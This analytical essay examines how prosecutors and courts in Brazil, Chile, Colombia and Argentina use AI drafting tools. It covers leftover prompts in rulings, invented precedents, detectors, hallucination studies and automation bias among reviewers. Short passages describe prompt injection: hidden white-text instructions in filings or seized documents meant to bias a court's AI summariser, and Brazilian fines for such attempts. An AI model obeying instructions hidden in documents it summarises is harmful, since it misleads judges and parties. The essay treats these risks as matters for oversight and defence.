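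Even this mild proposal seems to have stalled. The version in CNMP (2024) still had blanks for its number and date. In *A regulação normativa do uso da inteligência artificial*, Assunção (2025), a prosecutor in the state of Paraná, treated the proposal as still under discussion. The list of new norms for the first half of 2026 in CNMP (2026) has 24 entries, none on AI drafting, and the Brazilian press does not appear to have reported an adoption since. Brazil's courts, by contrast, have had Resolution 615 since 2025, in which CNJ calls for audits of AI tools' performance, reliability and bias.

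Some state offices have written their own rules. MPMG's *Resolução Conjunta PGJ CGMP nº 6, de 4 de junho de 2025* (2025) bars prosecutors, staff, interns and contractors in Minas Gerais from delegating their duty to supervise and assess AI output. They may enter personal data only into tools that keep it confidential, and must anonymise it first if the tool feeds users' data back into the system. The office keeps usage records for its official tools, but their stated purpose is to trace security incidents, not to check whether filings were accurate. The records would not cover a prosecutor's private chatbot account. The resolution does not require anyone to tell the court or the defence that a tool wrote part of the text.

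In January 2026 the Minas Gerais inspectorate added responsible use of AI to the rules for its inspections of prosecutors (MPMG, 2026). Inspectors use an electronic form and an interview, so they probably rely on prosecutors to be honest about any AI use outside the official tools. The inspectorate of MPMA, the prosecution service in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, issued non-binding guidance on ChatGPT that cites biased results and the lack of rules.

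Prosecutors' offices can easily share AI tools. In February 2026, the planning director of Maranhão's prosecution service recommended joining Suíte Brasil.IA, a set of AI tools developed by other public bodies, with no transfer of money between the partners (Mendes, 2026). CNMP also has a national platform, MP Digital, where prosecution services share digital products. A prosecutor in one state may therefore use a tool from another state without being bound by the rules that apply to its developers.

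Brazil's Attorney General's Office (AGU) represents the federal government in court and does not prosecute crimes. Camacho dates its agreement with OpenAI to March 2023. The AGU planned to build ChatGPT into its systems to summarise cases, suggest drafts and flag lawsuits that could cost the treasury a great deal. It promised human oversight, but Camacho found no clear explanation of how it would deal with hallucinations. The AGU's opponents usually risk money rather than prison, but a pensioner suing the government may find a long AI-drafted brief as hard to check as a criminal defendant would. Nogueira (2026), in *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial*, reported in November that federal auditors had found weak and fragmented AI regulation across public bodies. The government says it is preparing a single policy.

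### Colombia, Chile, Peru and Mexico

Much less information is available about AI drafting by prosecutors outside Brazil and Argentina. Camacho's survey covers judges and prosecutors in six countries and relies on cases that the press and civil-society groups uncovered. Its only example from Colombia's prosecution service is Fiscal Watson, its Peruvian and Mexican cases all involve judges, and Chile is not among the six. The hallucinations it describes all come from judges' decisions.

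This is weak evidence that prosecutors elsewhere avoid AI or check it better. An invented precedent becomes news when somebody looks it up, and the losing party in a ruling has a reason to check. A request to close a case may have no opponent. Chile's circular on Copilot Chat and the State of Mexico's ban on uploading files do not cover prosecutors, because they apply to judicial staff and prosecutors in both countries belong to separate institutions.

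### When a court's tool summarises a prosecutor's AI draft

Suppose a police report records that a witness thought the man in a photograph might be the attacker. The prosecutor's AI tool summarises the file and writes that the witness recognised him. The court's tool then summarises the charge for the judge's clerk and writes that an eyewitness identified the accused. The clerk would have to check the police report to find the mistake, because the court's summary matches the charge.

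If the court's tool had only the prosecutor's text to work from, its agreement with the prosecutor's tool is not independent confirmation. Even one round of summarising can introduce errors. Camacho cites research in which Victor, the sorting system at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, produced imprecise summaries that were used in selecting appeals. AI also makes long filings easier to write, and the longer they get, the more likely a busy clerk is to read only the summary. The defence may answer the charge in detail without seeing that summary or knowing that the tool has reduced its answer to one line.

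A prosecutor could also unknowingly pass instructions hidden in white text to the court's AI tool, in a document that the police seized from a third party. CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026) recognises this general kind of risk in filings, attachments, metadata and scanned text.

### What the defence would need

To contest a chain of summaries, the defence needs the original evidence and a page reference for each factual claim in the charge. The CNMP's Resolution 328 of March 2026, on digital evidence, is a possible model. Under it, the parties have access to the raw files, with their metadata and the codes that reveal tampering, and prosecutors cannot offer a processed copy instead. The parties can also request an independent examination of the originals, subject to secrecy. By the same logic, an AI summary of an interview should never replace the recording.

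Page references would expose many errors without anyone having to see a prompt. Routine access to prompts is harder to justify, because they can reveal a prosecutor's strategy or a protected witness's name, and defence lawyers would not want to hand over their own. But a lawyer who finds a nonexistent precedent in a charge, or a statement no witness made, has a good reason to ask how it got there. If the office has kept the prompt and the AI's answer, a judge could review them in private and release the part that explains the error.

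Equality between prosecution and defence depends partly on their tools. A public defender can subscribe to the same chatbot as a prosecutor, so the model may be the smallest part of the gap. The prosecution also has the investigation file in digital form, its own past filings and, in some offices, a secure system. A defender with a consumer account has to anonymise the client's papers by hand or risk exposing them. Camacho recalls that some lawyers could not connect to hearings when courts moved online during the pandemic, and she expects AI to favour people who are already connected and digitally skilled. An institutional licence for public defenders would help with confidentiality, but much less with a file that arrives late or as unsearchable scanned images. Equality would also require prosecutors to hand over the file in the searchable form that their own tool had read.

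## Errors that reached signed decisions

The defence can still correct a mistake in a charge at the hearing. Once a judge has signed a judgment, the parties can usually only appeal, and they must first notice the error. In most of the known cases, an official left part of a chatbot conversation in the text or cited something that does not exist. Brazilian courts have also caught litigants trying to influence the court's own AI tool.

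### Prompts and replies left in the text

On 6 October 2026 the Ninth Chamber of the Santiago Court of Appeals signed a ruling that included a prompt for an AI drafting tool. The case was an ordinary debt claim by an agricultural company on a promissory note for US$54,573.18. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) reports that the appeal had been pending for two years. The prompt told the model that it was an appeals judge who had to draft the reasoning "[rechazando/acogiendo]" (rejecting/upholding) the appeal. The user was supposed to delete one of the two words but had deleted neither.

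CNN Chile's *¿SentencIA?* (2026) quotes the prompt at greater length. The prompt asked for the reasoning from the fourth paragraph onwards, in the third person and present tense, in at most 750 words. Cooperativa's *Eres un juez* (2026) adds that it set compulsory connecting words and spelling rules, and asked for a summary of the act or omission under challenge and of the constitutional guarantee at stake. Such a summary fits the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action that Chile's appeals courts hear in large numbers, but makes no sense in a debt claim. The clerk had probably reused a template written for those constitutional cases, which would suggest that somebody in the court used AI routinely.

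It is less clear what the tool wrote in this case. La Prensa Austral quotes the operative part, a stock sentence confirming the lower court's decision, and neither it nor CNN Chile quotes any paragraph that reads like the model's answer. Someone may have pasted the template into the document and never run it. The parties would then have received no AI reasoning, but the review would have failed just as badly, because a judge, a substitute judge and a lawyer sitting as a temporary member of the court all signed a document that opened with the instructions.

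The document was on the judiciary's public portal, and the press had it a day after the signing. The court gave the substitute *relator*, the clerk who had handled the case, 24 hours to explain. El Mostrador's *Corte de Santiago bajo polémica por uso de IA* (2026) also attributes the error to the clerk in its headline. The chamber then issued a correction that removed the instructions, according to BioBioChile's *Corte rectifica fallo tras polémica por uso de IA* (2026). Once the parties have been notified of a judgment, Chilean procedure lets the court correct copying errors but not change the decision. The correction did not establish whether the three signatories had considered the appeal.

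The August circular authorising only Copilot Chat already existed, although La Prensa Austral wrote that the judiciary had no rules of its own on AI. The circular's stated purpose was to protect confidentiality, so a clerk could have complied with it and still left the prompt in the ruling. The press accounts do not name the tool the clerk used.

A month later a journalist showed that the Santiago ruling was not unique. In *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva*, an investigation for the Chilean journalism centre CIPER, Miranda Lozano (2026) searched the judiciary's public databases for typical chatbot openings, such as "Claro, aquí tienes" ("Sure, here you have") and "Perfecto, con base en tu instrucción" ("Perfect, based on your instruction"). She found at least nine decisions with copied AI replies, from civil, criminal, labour and family courts and from courts of appeal. The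 judiciary had not answered her questions about them by publication.

The method is simple and repeatable, but it finds only users who copied the chatbot's opening line along with the answer. It would have missed the Santiago ruling, where the leftover text was the user's instruction, not the reply. Someone also has to read each result, since a witness or a party could have used the same everyday words. CIPER published a summary table of the nine cases, so readers can check them.

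The worst of the nine is a judgment of 21 March 2025 from the First Civil Court of Puente Alto, on the southern edge of Santiago. A bank was trying to seize a debtor's property to recover more than 11.7 million pesos, a debt that had begun as a student loan. The court rejected the debtor's defences in a judgment that still included the chatbot's reply. The reply contained the phrase "the reasoning and operative part" and a promise of absolute fidelity to a model text that the user had supplied. The user had therefore asked for the decision as well as the grounds, apparently by giving the chatbot an earlier judgment to imitate.

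Miranda Lozano writes that the algorithm ruled the debt valid, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The reply also refers to a "specific instruction", which may have included the outcome. Lillo, the law professor who surveyed Chilean civil judges, told her that the tool had supplied the grounds for the decision instead of only supporting the judge, and that someone had therefore delegated a judgment nobody should be able to delegate. His criticism holds even if the judge chose the result, because a debtor's defences need individual answers, and a tool copying the structure of another case may have supplied that case's answers.

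The judge could have caught the leftover reply by reading the text once, and so could the clerk, if one prepared it. The debtor and the bank, which had won, both had access to the judgment. The reply stayed in a public database for almost twenty months before CIPER reported it.

In Iquique, in northern Chile, a criminal trial court acquitted a man of violent robbery. The chatbot's reply appears in the passage of the judgment that assesses the security-camera recordings. Such courts normally have three judges, who must weigh the evidence they saw at the hearing. If a judge wrote the assessment and asked the chatbot only to tidy the wording, the harm may have been slight. If the chatbot produced the assessment from a short description, the court based its doubt about the defendant's guilt on an assessment of images the chatbot had never seen. Readers of the judgment cannot tell which happened.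 The defendant had no reason to complain, so only the prosecutor or the victim was likely to look for a mistake.

As in Chile, an AI reply remained in the text of a criminal judgment from Esquel, in southern Argentina. A higher court annulled the judgment in 2025.

### A conviction drafted before the trial had ended

In 2025, a trial in Cali, Colombia, for sexual offences against a child had reached closing arguments when the defence opened the digital case file and found an AI-assisted conviction with a sentence of 18 years. The text had not yet become a judgment, but El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that it contained transcribed testimony, legal analysis and express conclusions about guilt, and that it bore a signature.

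The defence asked for the judge's removal, arguing that she had prejudged the case, and when that failed it brought a tutela. According to the Supreme Court's judgment, *STP21973 2025* (2025), the trial court explained that a clerk had uploaded the document by mistake, and that it was a draft to which the judge was only meant to add the parties' closing arguments. This explanation makes the draft look worse, because if only the closing arguments were missing, the evidence had been weighed and the sentence fixed before the defence had finished speaking.

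The Supreme Court held that the existence of the early draft raised reasonable doubts about the judge's neutrality, and it sent the case to another judge without undoing the trial so far. A judge could plausibly reply that she often starts drafting early, as judges did before they had AI, and would have rewritten the text if the defence had persuaded her. The court also identified passages that, in its view, showed that generative AI had structured the analysis of the evidence. El Cronista does not explain how the court recognised them.

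AI probably makes this problem more common because it makes a complete draft faster to write. A clerk who needed three days to write a conviction would normally wait until the trial was over. If it takes only an hour, the clerk has little reason to wait, and the judge may hear the closing arguments with a finished text on the screen.

### Precedents and quotations that do not exist

In the best-known early case of an invented precedent in a ruling, a federal judge in Acre, in the Brazilian Amazon, signed a judgment in 2023 that cited decisions of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) which ChatGPT had made up. The losing side's lawyer looked for the decisions and found that they did not exist. The judge attributed the passage to a member of staff. Either of them could have caught the error before the signing by spending a few minutes on the STJ's public search engine.

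Current models invent case numbers far less often than earlier ones did. A later case from Colombia shows a subtler version of the problem, although nobody has established that AI caused it. In November 2025, the civil chamber of the Corte Suprema de Justicia (2025), in *STC17832-2025*, set aside an order of the appeals tribunal in Sincelejo. The tribunal had cited two real rulings on the right subject, but the passages it quoted were not in them.

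The dispute was about whether a creditor had let her case lapse. Colombian courts must close an enforcement case of this kind if it stays inactive for two years. On 11 July 2024, after more than two years of inactivity, the creditor asked the court at 9:37 a.m. to seize part of the debtor's wages, and the debtor asked it at 3:08 p.m. to close the case. The tribunal decided that the creditor's request, though filed first, did not count because the two years had already run out. It quoted the Supreme Court to that effect and closed the case.

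When the creditor brought a tutela, the Supreme Court checked both of its own rulings against the tribunal's quotations. The closest match to the first quotation described the rule more broadly, covering "any action" by the court or a party, "of any nature", that moved the case towards its goal. The second quotation had no counterpart, yet it decided the appeal because it denied any effect to a filing made after the deadline. The Court found that the tribunal's conclusion depended entirely on these passages. It gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide the appeal again and ordered the judicial school to circulate the ruling.

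The tribunal had defended its order, and the Supreme Court did not find that anyone there had used AI. It quoted the Constitutional Court's warning that unnoticed hallucinations can make a judgment's reasoning false and violate due process, and added that judges must verify sources whether or not they use AI. It is reasonable to suspect a chatbot, since models produce real case numbers with invented wording when they have learned only roughly what a ruling is about. But the real ruling repeated the chamber's earlier holdings, so a clerk could have copied the first quotation from another judgment and attached the wrong number, as clerks did long before 2023. The second quotation is harder to explain that way.

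The mistake was discovered by luck. The creditor's tutela, as the Court summarises it, argued about the dates and effect of her request, not the quotation. But it went to judges of the chamber that the tribunal had misquoted, who were well placed to notice the error. The quotation might well have passed if the tribunal had attributed it to a provincial court. The creditor's lawyer could also have caught the error by opening the two rulings on the Supreme Court's website, but many lawyers would assume that a tribunal had copied a quotation correctly.

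### Instructions that litigants hide in filings

In the cases above, the mistake came from the official or the tool. Litigants can also try to cause mistakes on purpose, and Cuarto Poder reports that Brazilian judges imposed fines for hidden instructions meant to do this.

The fines show that courts treat hiding instructions in a filing as misconduct, whether or not it works. They are not evidence that a hidden instruction has ever changed a decision, because courts imposed them in cases where someone noticed. A successful instruction would make the summary lean slightly towards one side, with no odd phrase or false case number to reveal it. The opposing lawyer would be best placed to notice, since they have the same filing, but they may never see the summary.

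### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

Comparing CIPER's nine decisions with the number of judgments that Chilean courts issue does not show how common the problem is. The number of known cases is N × p × q, where N is the number of decisions issued with AI help, p is the share of them that contain a serious fault, and q is the share of those faults that leave a trace somebody finds. If every fault came to light, nine known cases would mean nine faulty decisions, but if only one in a hundred did, they would mean nine hundred. Nobody knows q, and the surveys of judges are too weak to estimate N.

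Leftover chatbot text is also a poor measure of whether a decision is wrong. The Santiago ruling may have reached the correct result, while a judgment with no trace of a chatbot may rest on a misquoted precedent. Leftover text does reliably show that nobody read the final version carefully. Searches for it will miss officials who delete the chatbot's opening line and adjust the formatting, although some of them check the substance no better.

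The way people find errors also distorts the sample. A losing party with a lawyer has a reason to look up citations, while a tenant who did not answer an eviction claim or a defendant who has just won an acquittal has much less reason or none. Courts also publish only some of their decisions, and family cases are often confidential.

International counts have the same problem. According to Cuarto Poder, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,086 decisions worldwide involving AI-invented citations as of 27 September 2026, 1,430 of them from the United States. The American share probably reflects how often judges there write about the problem and how easily researchers can search their decisions, as well as how often lawyers and litigants there use AI. Most of these errors were in filings by lawyers or people representing themselves. Judges and opponents have good reason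 to check a filing, but people reading a judge's decision are inclined to trust it, so the low number of known judicial errors is weak evidence that judges make fewer of them.

Researchers could measure how often errors reach signed decisions without knowing who had used AI. They would draw a random sample of signed decisions, look up every citation, compare each quotation with its source and check the stated facts against the case file. They would then do the same for decisions from 2021, before chatbots were available, since human clerks also misquote. Checking citations would take little work, because a program could test whether each case number exists and leave only the quotations for a person. Comparing the facts with the case file would take far more work, and the courts would have to grant access.

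### AI-text detectors

As a shortcut, some courts and lawyers have turned to programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Many of these detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, assuming that people choose less predictable words. Others learn to tell human and machine writing apart from samples of each. Both kinds give a score, usually a percentage, but neither can identify anything in the text that proves where it came from.

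In 2026 Colombia's Supreme Court rejected a lawyer's brief that Winston AI, a commercial detector, had scored as largely machine-written. Lawyers then ran the court's own ruling through detectors and got high AI scores for that too. The court may have used AI to write the ruling, or the detectors may have been reacting to legal prose, which is very predictable whoever writes it because it repeats set phrases, quotes statutes at length and follows a fixed order. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, and anyone who accepts a high score as sufficient evidence against the lawyer must also accept it against the court.

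There were earlier reasons for caution about AI detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of its low accuracy. That year, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on essays people had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. Detectors have since improved, but so have the models whose text they are meant to recognise, and a user can lower the score by rewriting a few sentences.

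Even a good AI detector could produce mostly false accusations if a court used it on every text. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 10,000 judgments, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 450 judgments written by AI and 475 written by people. A court could reasonably use a detector's score to decide which texts to read more closely, but not to punish anyone or to reject a brief.

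The larger objection is that a detector tests for AI authorship, which doesn't establish whether a text is accurate. A judge may have checked every line of an AI draft, and a clerk may have invented a quotation without any help. The civil chamber used a better method in the Sincelejo case when it opened the two rulings and compared the words. This gave a certain answer without relying on a theory about who or what had written them. A court that doubts a brief can do the same, and can ask the lawyer to produce the source.

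### How often legal tools hallucinate

Tests of the tools do produce error rates, but for answers rather than finished judgments. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions about American law to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before answering. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and GPT-4, working without such a database, did so 43% of the time.

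The researchers made the questions difficult on purpose and based some on a false premise to see whether the tool would correct it. Ordinary requests would produce fewer errors. They ran the tests in 2024, so the figures describe products that are now well out of date. Their definition is still useful because it includes citing a real case for something it does not hold. The Sincelejo tribunal made this type of error, which a search for nonexistent case numbers would miss.

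Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to court conditions because they examined finished work. They assigned 127 law students to complete realistic legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. Students using Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while those using o1-preview, which had no legal database, submitted more. Retrieval seems to have removed most of the extra risk, at least for students who knew that someone would grade their work, but a clerk with forty files to finish may check less.

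Lawyers make mistakes too, so a fair test of legal AI tools has to include them. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared AI tools with lawyers on about 200 questions in its October 2025 report on legal research. Three specialised legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer, so it is not a hallucination rate. The results still make it hard to argue that courts should avoid these tools simply because they are sometimes wrong.

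If a tool gets 2% of citations wrong and the errors are independent, a judgment with ten citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation. At a 17% error rate, the chance would be about 84%. Even a much better tool than those of 2024 would therefore regularly produce faulty drafts in a court that issues thousands of judgments a year. The error rate in signed decisions would depend on how many of those drafts the clerk or the judge caught.

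All three studies used American law and questions in English. Models are trained on far more American case law than rulings from, for example, a provincial court in Argentina, so they may well do worse on those rulings unless the tool retrieves the text. Neither the STF nor the STJ appears to have published a comparable test of MARIA or Logos. They could run one using appeals that their staff have already summarised by hand. The tool would summarise the same files, and lawyers who don't know which summary is which would look for missing arguments.

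## What human review requires and whether it works

Almost every rule in the region relies on the person who signs a judgment to catch any faults in the AI's draft. Cuarto Poder sums up the common position as "the machine sorts, summarises and alerts; the judge decides". Brazil's Resolution 615 requires human review, and Colombia's Constitutional Court took a similar view in ruling T-323 of 2024. In Argentina, the Poder Judicial de Río Negro's *Protocolo IAGen* makes judges, officials and employees responsible for verifying whatever they transfer from a search into a judicial act.

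A judge could claim to have complied with most such rules after reading a draft once. But human review, in which the person who signs an AI draft reads, checks and corrects it, involves at least five tasks, and a judge can do one well and skip the others.

### Five separate tasks

**Deciding the outcome before drafting.** The judge reads the file, decides each claim and notes the main grounds before anyone opens the AI tool. Chilean appeals courts already work in roughly this order, because the judges vote before one of them drafts. A judge who sits alone does not have this vote, and a complete draft can arrive before the judge has formed a view, as the trial in Cali showed.

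Reviewing a draft includes checking that each ruling it cites exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point for which it is cited. A program can check that the ruling exists and, if it has the full text, that the quotation is accurate. To check that the ruling supports the point, a person has to read it and know whether a later ruling has changed the rule.

The reviewer checks each factual claim against the file by finding the page behind every date, amount and statement. This catches invented and distorted facts but not omissions, since every sentence in a draft can be accurate while a whole defence is missing. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list the claims and defences in the parties' own filings and look for each one in the draft.

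Nobody can weigh the evidence from the draft alone. A statement in the draft that a witness was consistent is already an assessment, and the judge needs the testimony or the recording to make their own.

Judges who rewrite an AI-drafted paragraph in their own words tend to notice when one sentence does not follow from another. Rewriting is weak evidence of review, though, because a person can change the wording without checking anything, and a sound paragraph may need no changes. It is most useful for the few passages that determine the outcome.

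A clerk can check citations and find page references, but weighing evidence and deciding the case are the judge's job. Those two tasks leave the least trace in the final text.

### Chile's first judicial AI policy

Chile's Supreme Court approved the judiciary's first AI policy on 23 October 2026, about two weeks after the Santiago ruling became a scandal. T13's *Aprueban política de uso de IA en el Poder Judicial* (2026) reported on 26 October that the text would appear within days. On 10 November Miranda Lozano still described it as forthcoming, and the judiciary does not appear to have released it since. The public knows about the policy through announcements and press summaries.

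Chile's Supreme Court bars AI systems from deciding cases, assessing evidence or serving as the basis of a judgment, according to a French news digest (Yaktu, *Au Chili, la Cour suprême interdit à l’IA de trancher les affaires*, 2026). Judges and staff may use AI to support their work, but not in place of a judge's own assessment. The court's policy also covers how the judiciary designs, develops and evaluates its AI systems.

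Until then, Chile had relied on softer measures. *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a report by the Chilean Congress's advisers, describes a gradual approach based on official letters, ethics codes and recommendations, with little legislation. The judiciary's ethics code includes a duty to train regularly in AI. In February, the director of the judges' training school presented this duty to the school's council, along with plans for a guide for judges (Academia Judicial, *Acta 456*, 2026). The October policy is firmer, but it is still an internal rule rather than a statute.

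The ban on using AI as the basis of a judgment could be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it stops a judge from citing a chatbot's answer as a reason for a conclusion, as the president of Mexico's electoral chamber came close to doing in 2023. Read broadly, it stops a tool from writing any of the grounds. The narrow reading would not cover most of CIPER's nine cases, because none of those judges openly relied on the tool's authority. The broad reading would prohibit much of what people use AI drafting tools for. Without the text of the ban, a clerk in Santiago cannot know whether they may ask Copilot Chat for three paragraphs rejecting a defence that the judge has already decided to reject.

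CEJA distinguishes tools that support a decision from tools that generate rulings or replace the judge's will. This distinction works for Victor, which only sorts cases, but it is less helpful for a general assistant, which may summarise a petition and then write the judgment.

### The international standards

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in English in December 2025, set out fifteen principles. They treat AI as support under meaningful human control and do not allow a court to delegate its decisions to a generative system. They also call for accuracy, transparency and audits, so review is the responsibility of the institution as well as the individual judge. The guidelines give less detail on hallucinations than on these principles, so a court that adopts them still has to work out how to check citations.

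SCBA's *Res. 1719* (2026) takes Chile's rules as a model for regulating AI in the courts of Buenos Aires province. The draft would bar AI from issuing judgments or weighing evidence, according to El Día's *La Corte bonaerense prohíbe que la IA dicte sentencias o valore pruebas* (2026). These are two of Chile's three prohibitions. The headline presents the ban as already in place, but the court was still preparing the regulation.

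Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in her 2025 report to the General Assembly, *AI in judicial systems: promises and pitfalls*, that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal calls for a human judge. The report also warns against adopting AI because it is available, without first assessing the harm it could do and whether a less risky solution exists. A rule requiring review may not be enough to protect independence, because a judge may read every line of a draft and still depend on the ministry or company that chose the model, its instructions and the database it searches.

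Neither international text specifies how much checking is enough, but Spain has gone into more practical detail. *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026* (Delgado Martín, 2026) summarises the Spanish judiciary's instruction by which systems a judge may use, for what purposes and how. A 2023 Spanish decree-law had already required that court systems generate a draft only when the user wants one, that the user be able to change all of it, and that it have no effect as a decision until the judge validates the final text. The first requirement is the most useful for review, because it is harder for judges to reach their own decision before seeing a draft if the system automatically prepares one for every file.

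### Where polishing ends and reasoning begins

Many judges would accept that a tool may improve their prose but not reason for them. The prompt left in the Santiago ruling clearly violates that principle, because "rejecting/upholding" was still undecided and the model had to supply reasons for an outcome that no person had chosen. Given such a prompt, a model will probably produce reasons for one outcome, depending partly on which party's arguments take up more of the pasted text and partly on chance.

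Deleting one of the words would have fixed the outcome, but the model would still have had to find the grounds, which should be the judge's actual reasons. Four kinds of request show how the model's share grows:

| What the judge supplies | What the model adds | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finished paragraphs | Wording and order | Whether the meaning has changed |
| The outcome and a note of each ground | Full sentences and links between the grounds | Any fact, rule or inference not in the notes |
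| The outcome only | The grounds | Every statement, and whether these grounds actually persuaded the judge |
| The case file, with the outcome open | The outcome and the grounds | Everything, and the judge has to decide the case afresh |

A workable test is to compare the model's text with what the judge gave it. The judge has to verify or remove any statement of fact, rule of law or inference that appears only in the output, because the model added it. The test requires the input as well as the output, so it is much easier for the judge to apply at the time than for anyone else to apply later.

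Using AI only to polish the wording can still change a ruling. In Spanish, *no se acreditó que pagó* means nobody proved he paid, while *se acreditó que no pagó* means somebody proved he did not. An AI tool asked for shorter, more direct sentences could turn one into the other. In a debt claim the difference may not affect the result, because the debtor usually has to prove payment. In a criminal case, where doubt favours the accused, it could decide the verdict.

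A defender of heavier AI use could say that judges have always adopted arguments from lawyers' briefs and ideas from their clerks, and that a good ground is no worse for having come from a machine. This seems right if the judge has tested the ground and accepts it. But the other side has had the chance to answer an argument in a brief. If the judge adopts a ground that the model proposed and neither party raised, both parties first see it in the judgment.

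There is also some evidence that a writing tool affects what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. These were online participants with little at stake, and a judge who has heard a case for three days should be harder to influence. But the finding suggests that a judge who starts writing with an open mind may sincerely adopt the position the tool favours.

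### What experiments show about reviewers

Anchoring and automation bias are two well-studied tendencies that matter for human review. In anchoring, an initial figure or proposal pulls a person's later judgement towards it, even when they know it is irrelevant. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The experiments below took place outside Latin America, and none tested judges checking a complete AI-drafted judgment. No such trial with judges from the five countries appears to have been published.

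There is strong evidence that anchors influence judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all of them rejected the motion, yet the group awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who had not seen it.

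*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports an experiment in which 52 German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. An AI draft is a much more persuasive anchor than a die because it proposes an outcome and argues for it.

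An experiment in a real court produced a more reassuring result. Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, studied 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided on bail. The judge received a computer-generated risk assessment in randomly selected cases, and the assessments had little overall effect on the decisions. Only one judge took part, so the result may reflect that person's habits. It also may not apply to AI-drafted judgments, because a busy judge can ignore a risk score without doing extra work, but a judge who ignores a draft has to write the judgment.

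Studies of AI-written advice come closer to a court's situation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong but a careful reader of the interview notes could solve it. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The consultants who had also received a short introduction to writing prompts did worst.

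The results for GPT-4 are little guide to how often today's drafts are wrong. A study that plants errors avoids this problem because it tests the reviewer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports such a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases with a chatbot's recommendations, and for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Lillo is right that AI has reached Chile's courts ahead of the training that judges need, but this small study suggests that training alone would not be enough.

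Experience helps more, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A senior judge is therefore likely to catch more errors than a new clerk, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to the clerk.

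More accurate drafting tools could make the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If people read drafts in the same way, a clerk who rarely finds errors would be more likely to miss one when it appears. At the study's rates, a more accurate tool would still let fewer errors through overall, because reviewers would miss errors in 0.3% of drafts rather than 3.5%.

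People depend less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 participants. Designs that made people think before relying on the advice, for instance by first giving their own answer, reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked these designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Deciding first therefore protects a judge's independence, but the judge may also reject a good correction.

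This is a reason for courts to have judges write down the outcome and the main ground in two lines before opening the draft, which would take almost no time. Since review will always miss something, Socol de la Osa and Remolina (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at the bench*, make human verification only one part of their proposed framework, alongside tests before a court adopts a system, trusted data, a clear allocation of responsibility and repeated audits. They developed it after looking at early cases in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India, where each judge had used the technology differently.

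### How long a proper check takes

The experiments gave people time to review. Judges may not have it. Suppose that a ruling is eight pages long, with ten citations and fifteen factual claims, and that the draft comes from a tool that gives no page references. The times below are assumptions, not measurements:

| Step | Minutes per ruling |
|---|---|
| Reading the draft attentively | 15 |
| Opening and reading the source of 10 citations, at 3 minutes each | 30 |
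| Finding 15 factual claims in the file, at 2 minutes each | 30 |
| Total | 75 |

The average Brazilian judge issued about seven judgments per working day in 2019, or 35 a week. At 75 minutes each, checking all of them in this way would take almost 44 hours. If hearings and other duties take up half of a 40-hour week, the judge has 20 hours left, or about 34 minutes per judgment. In that time, the judge could fully check 16 judgments but would have to leave the other 19 unchecked.

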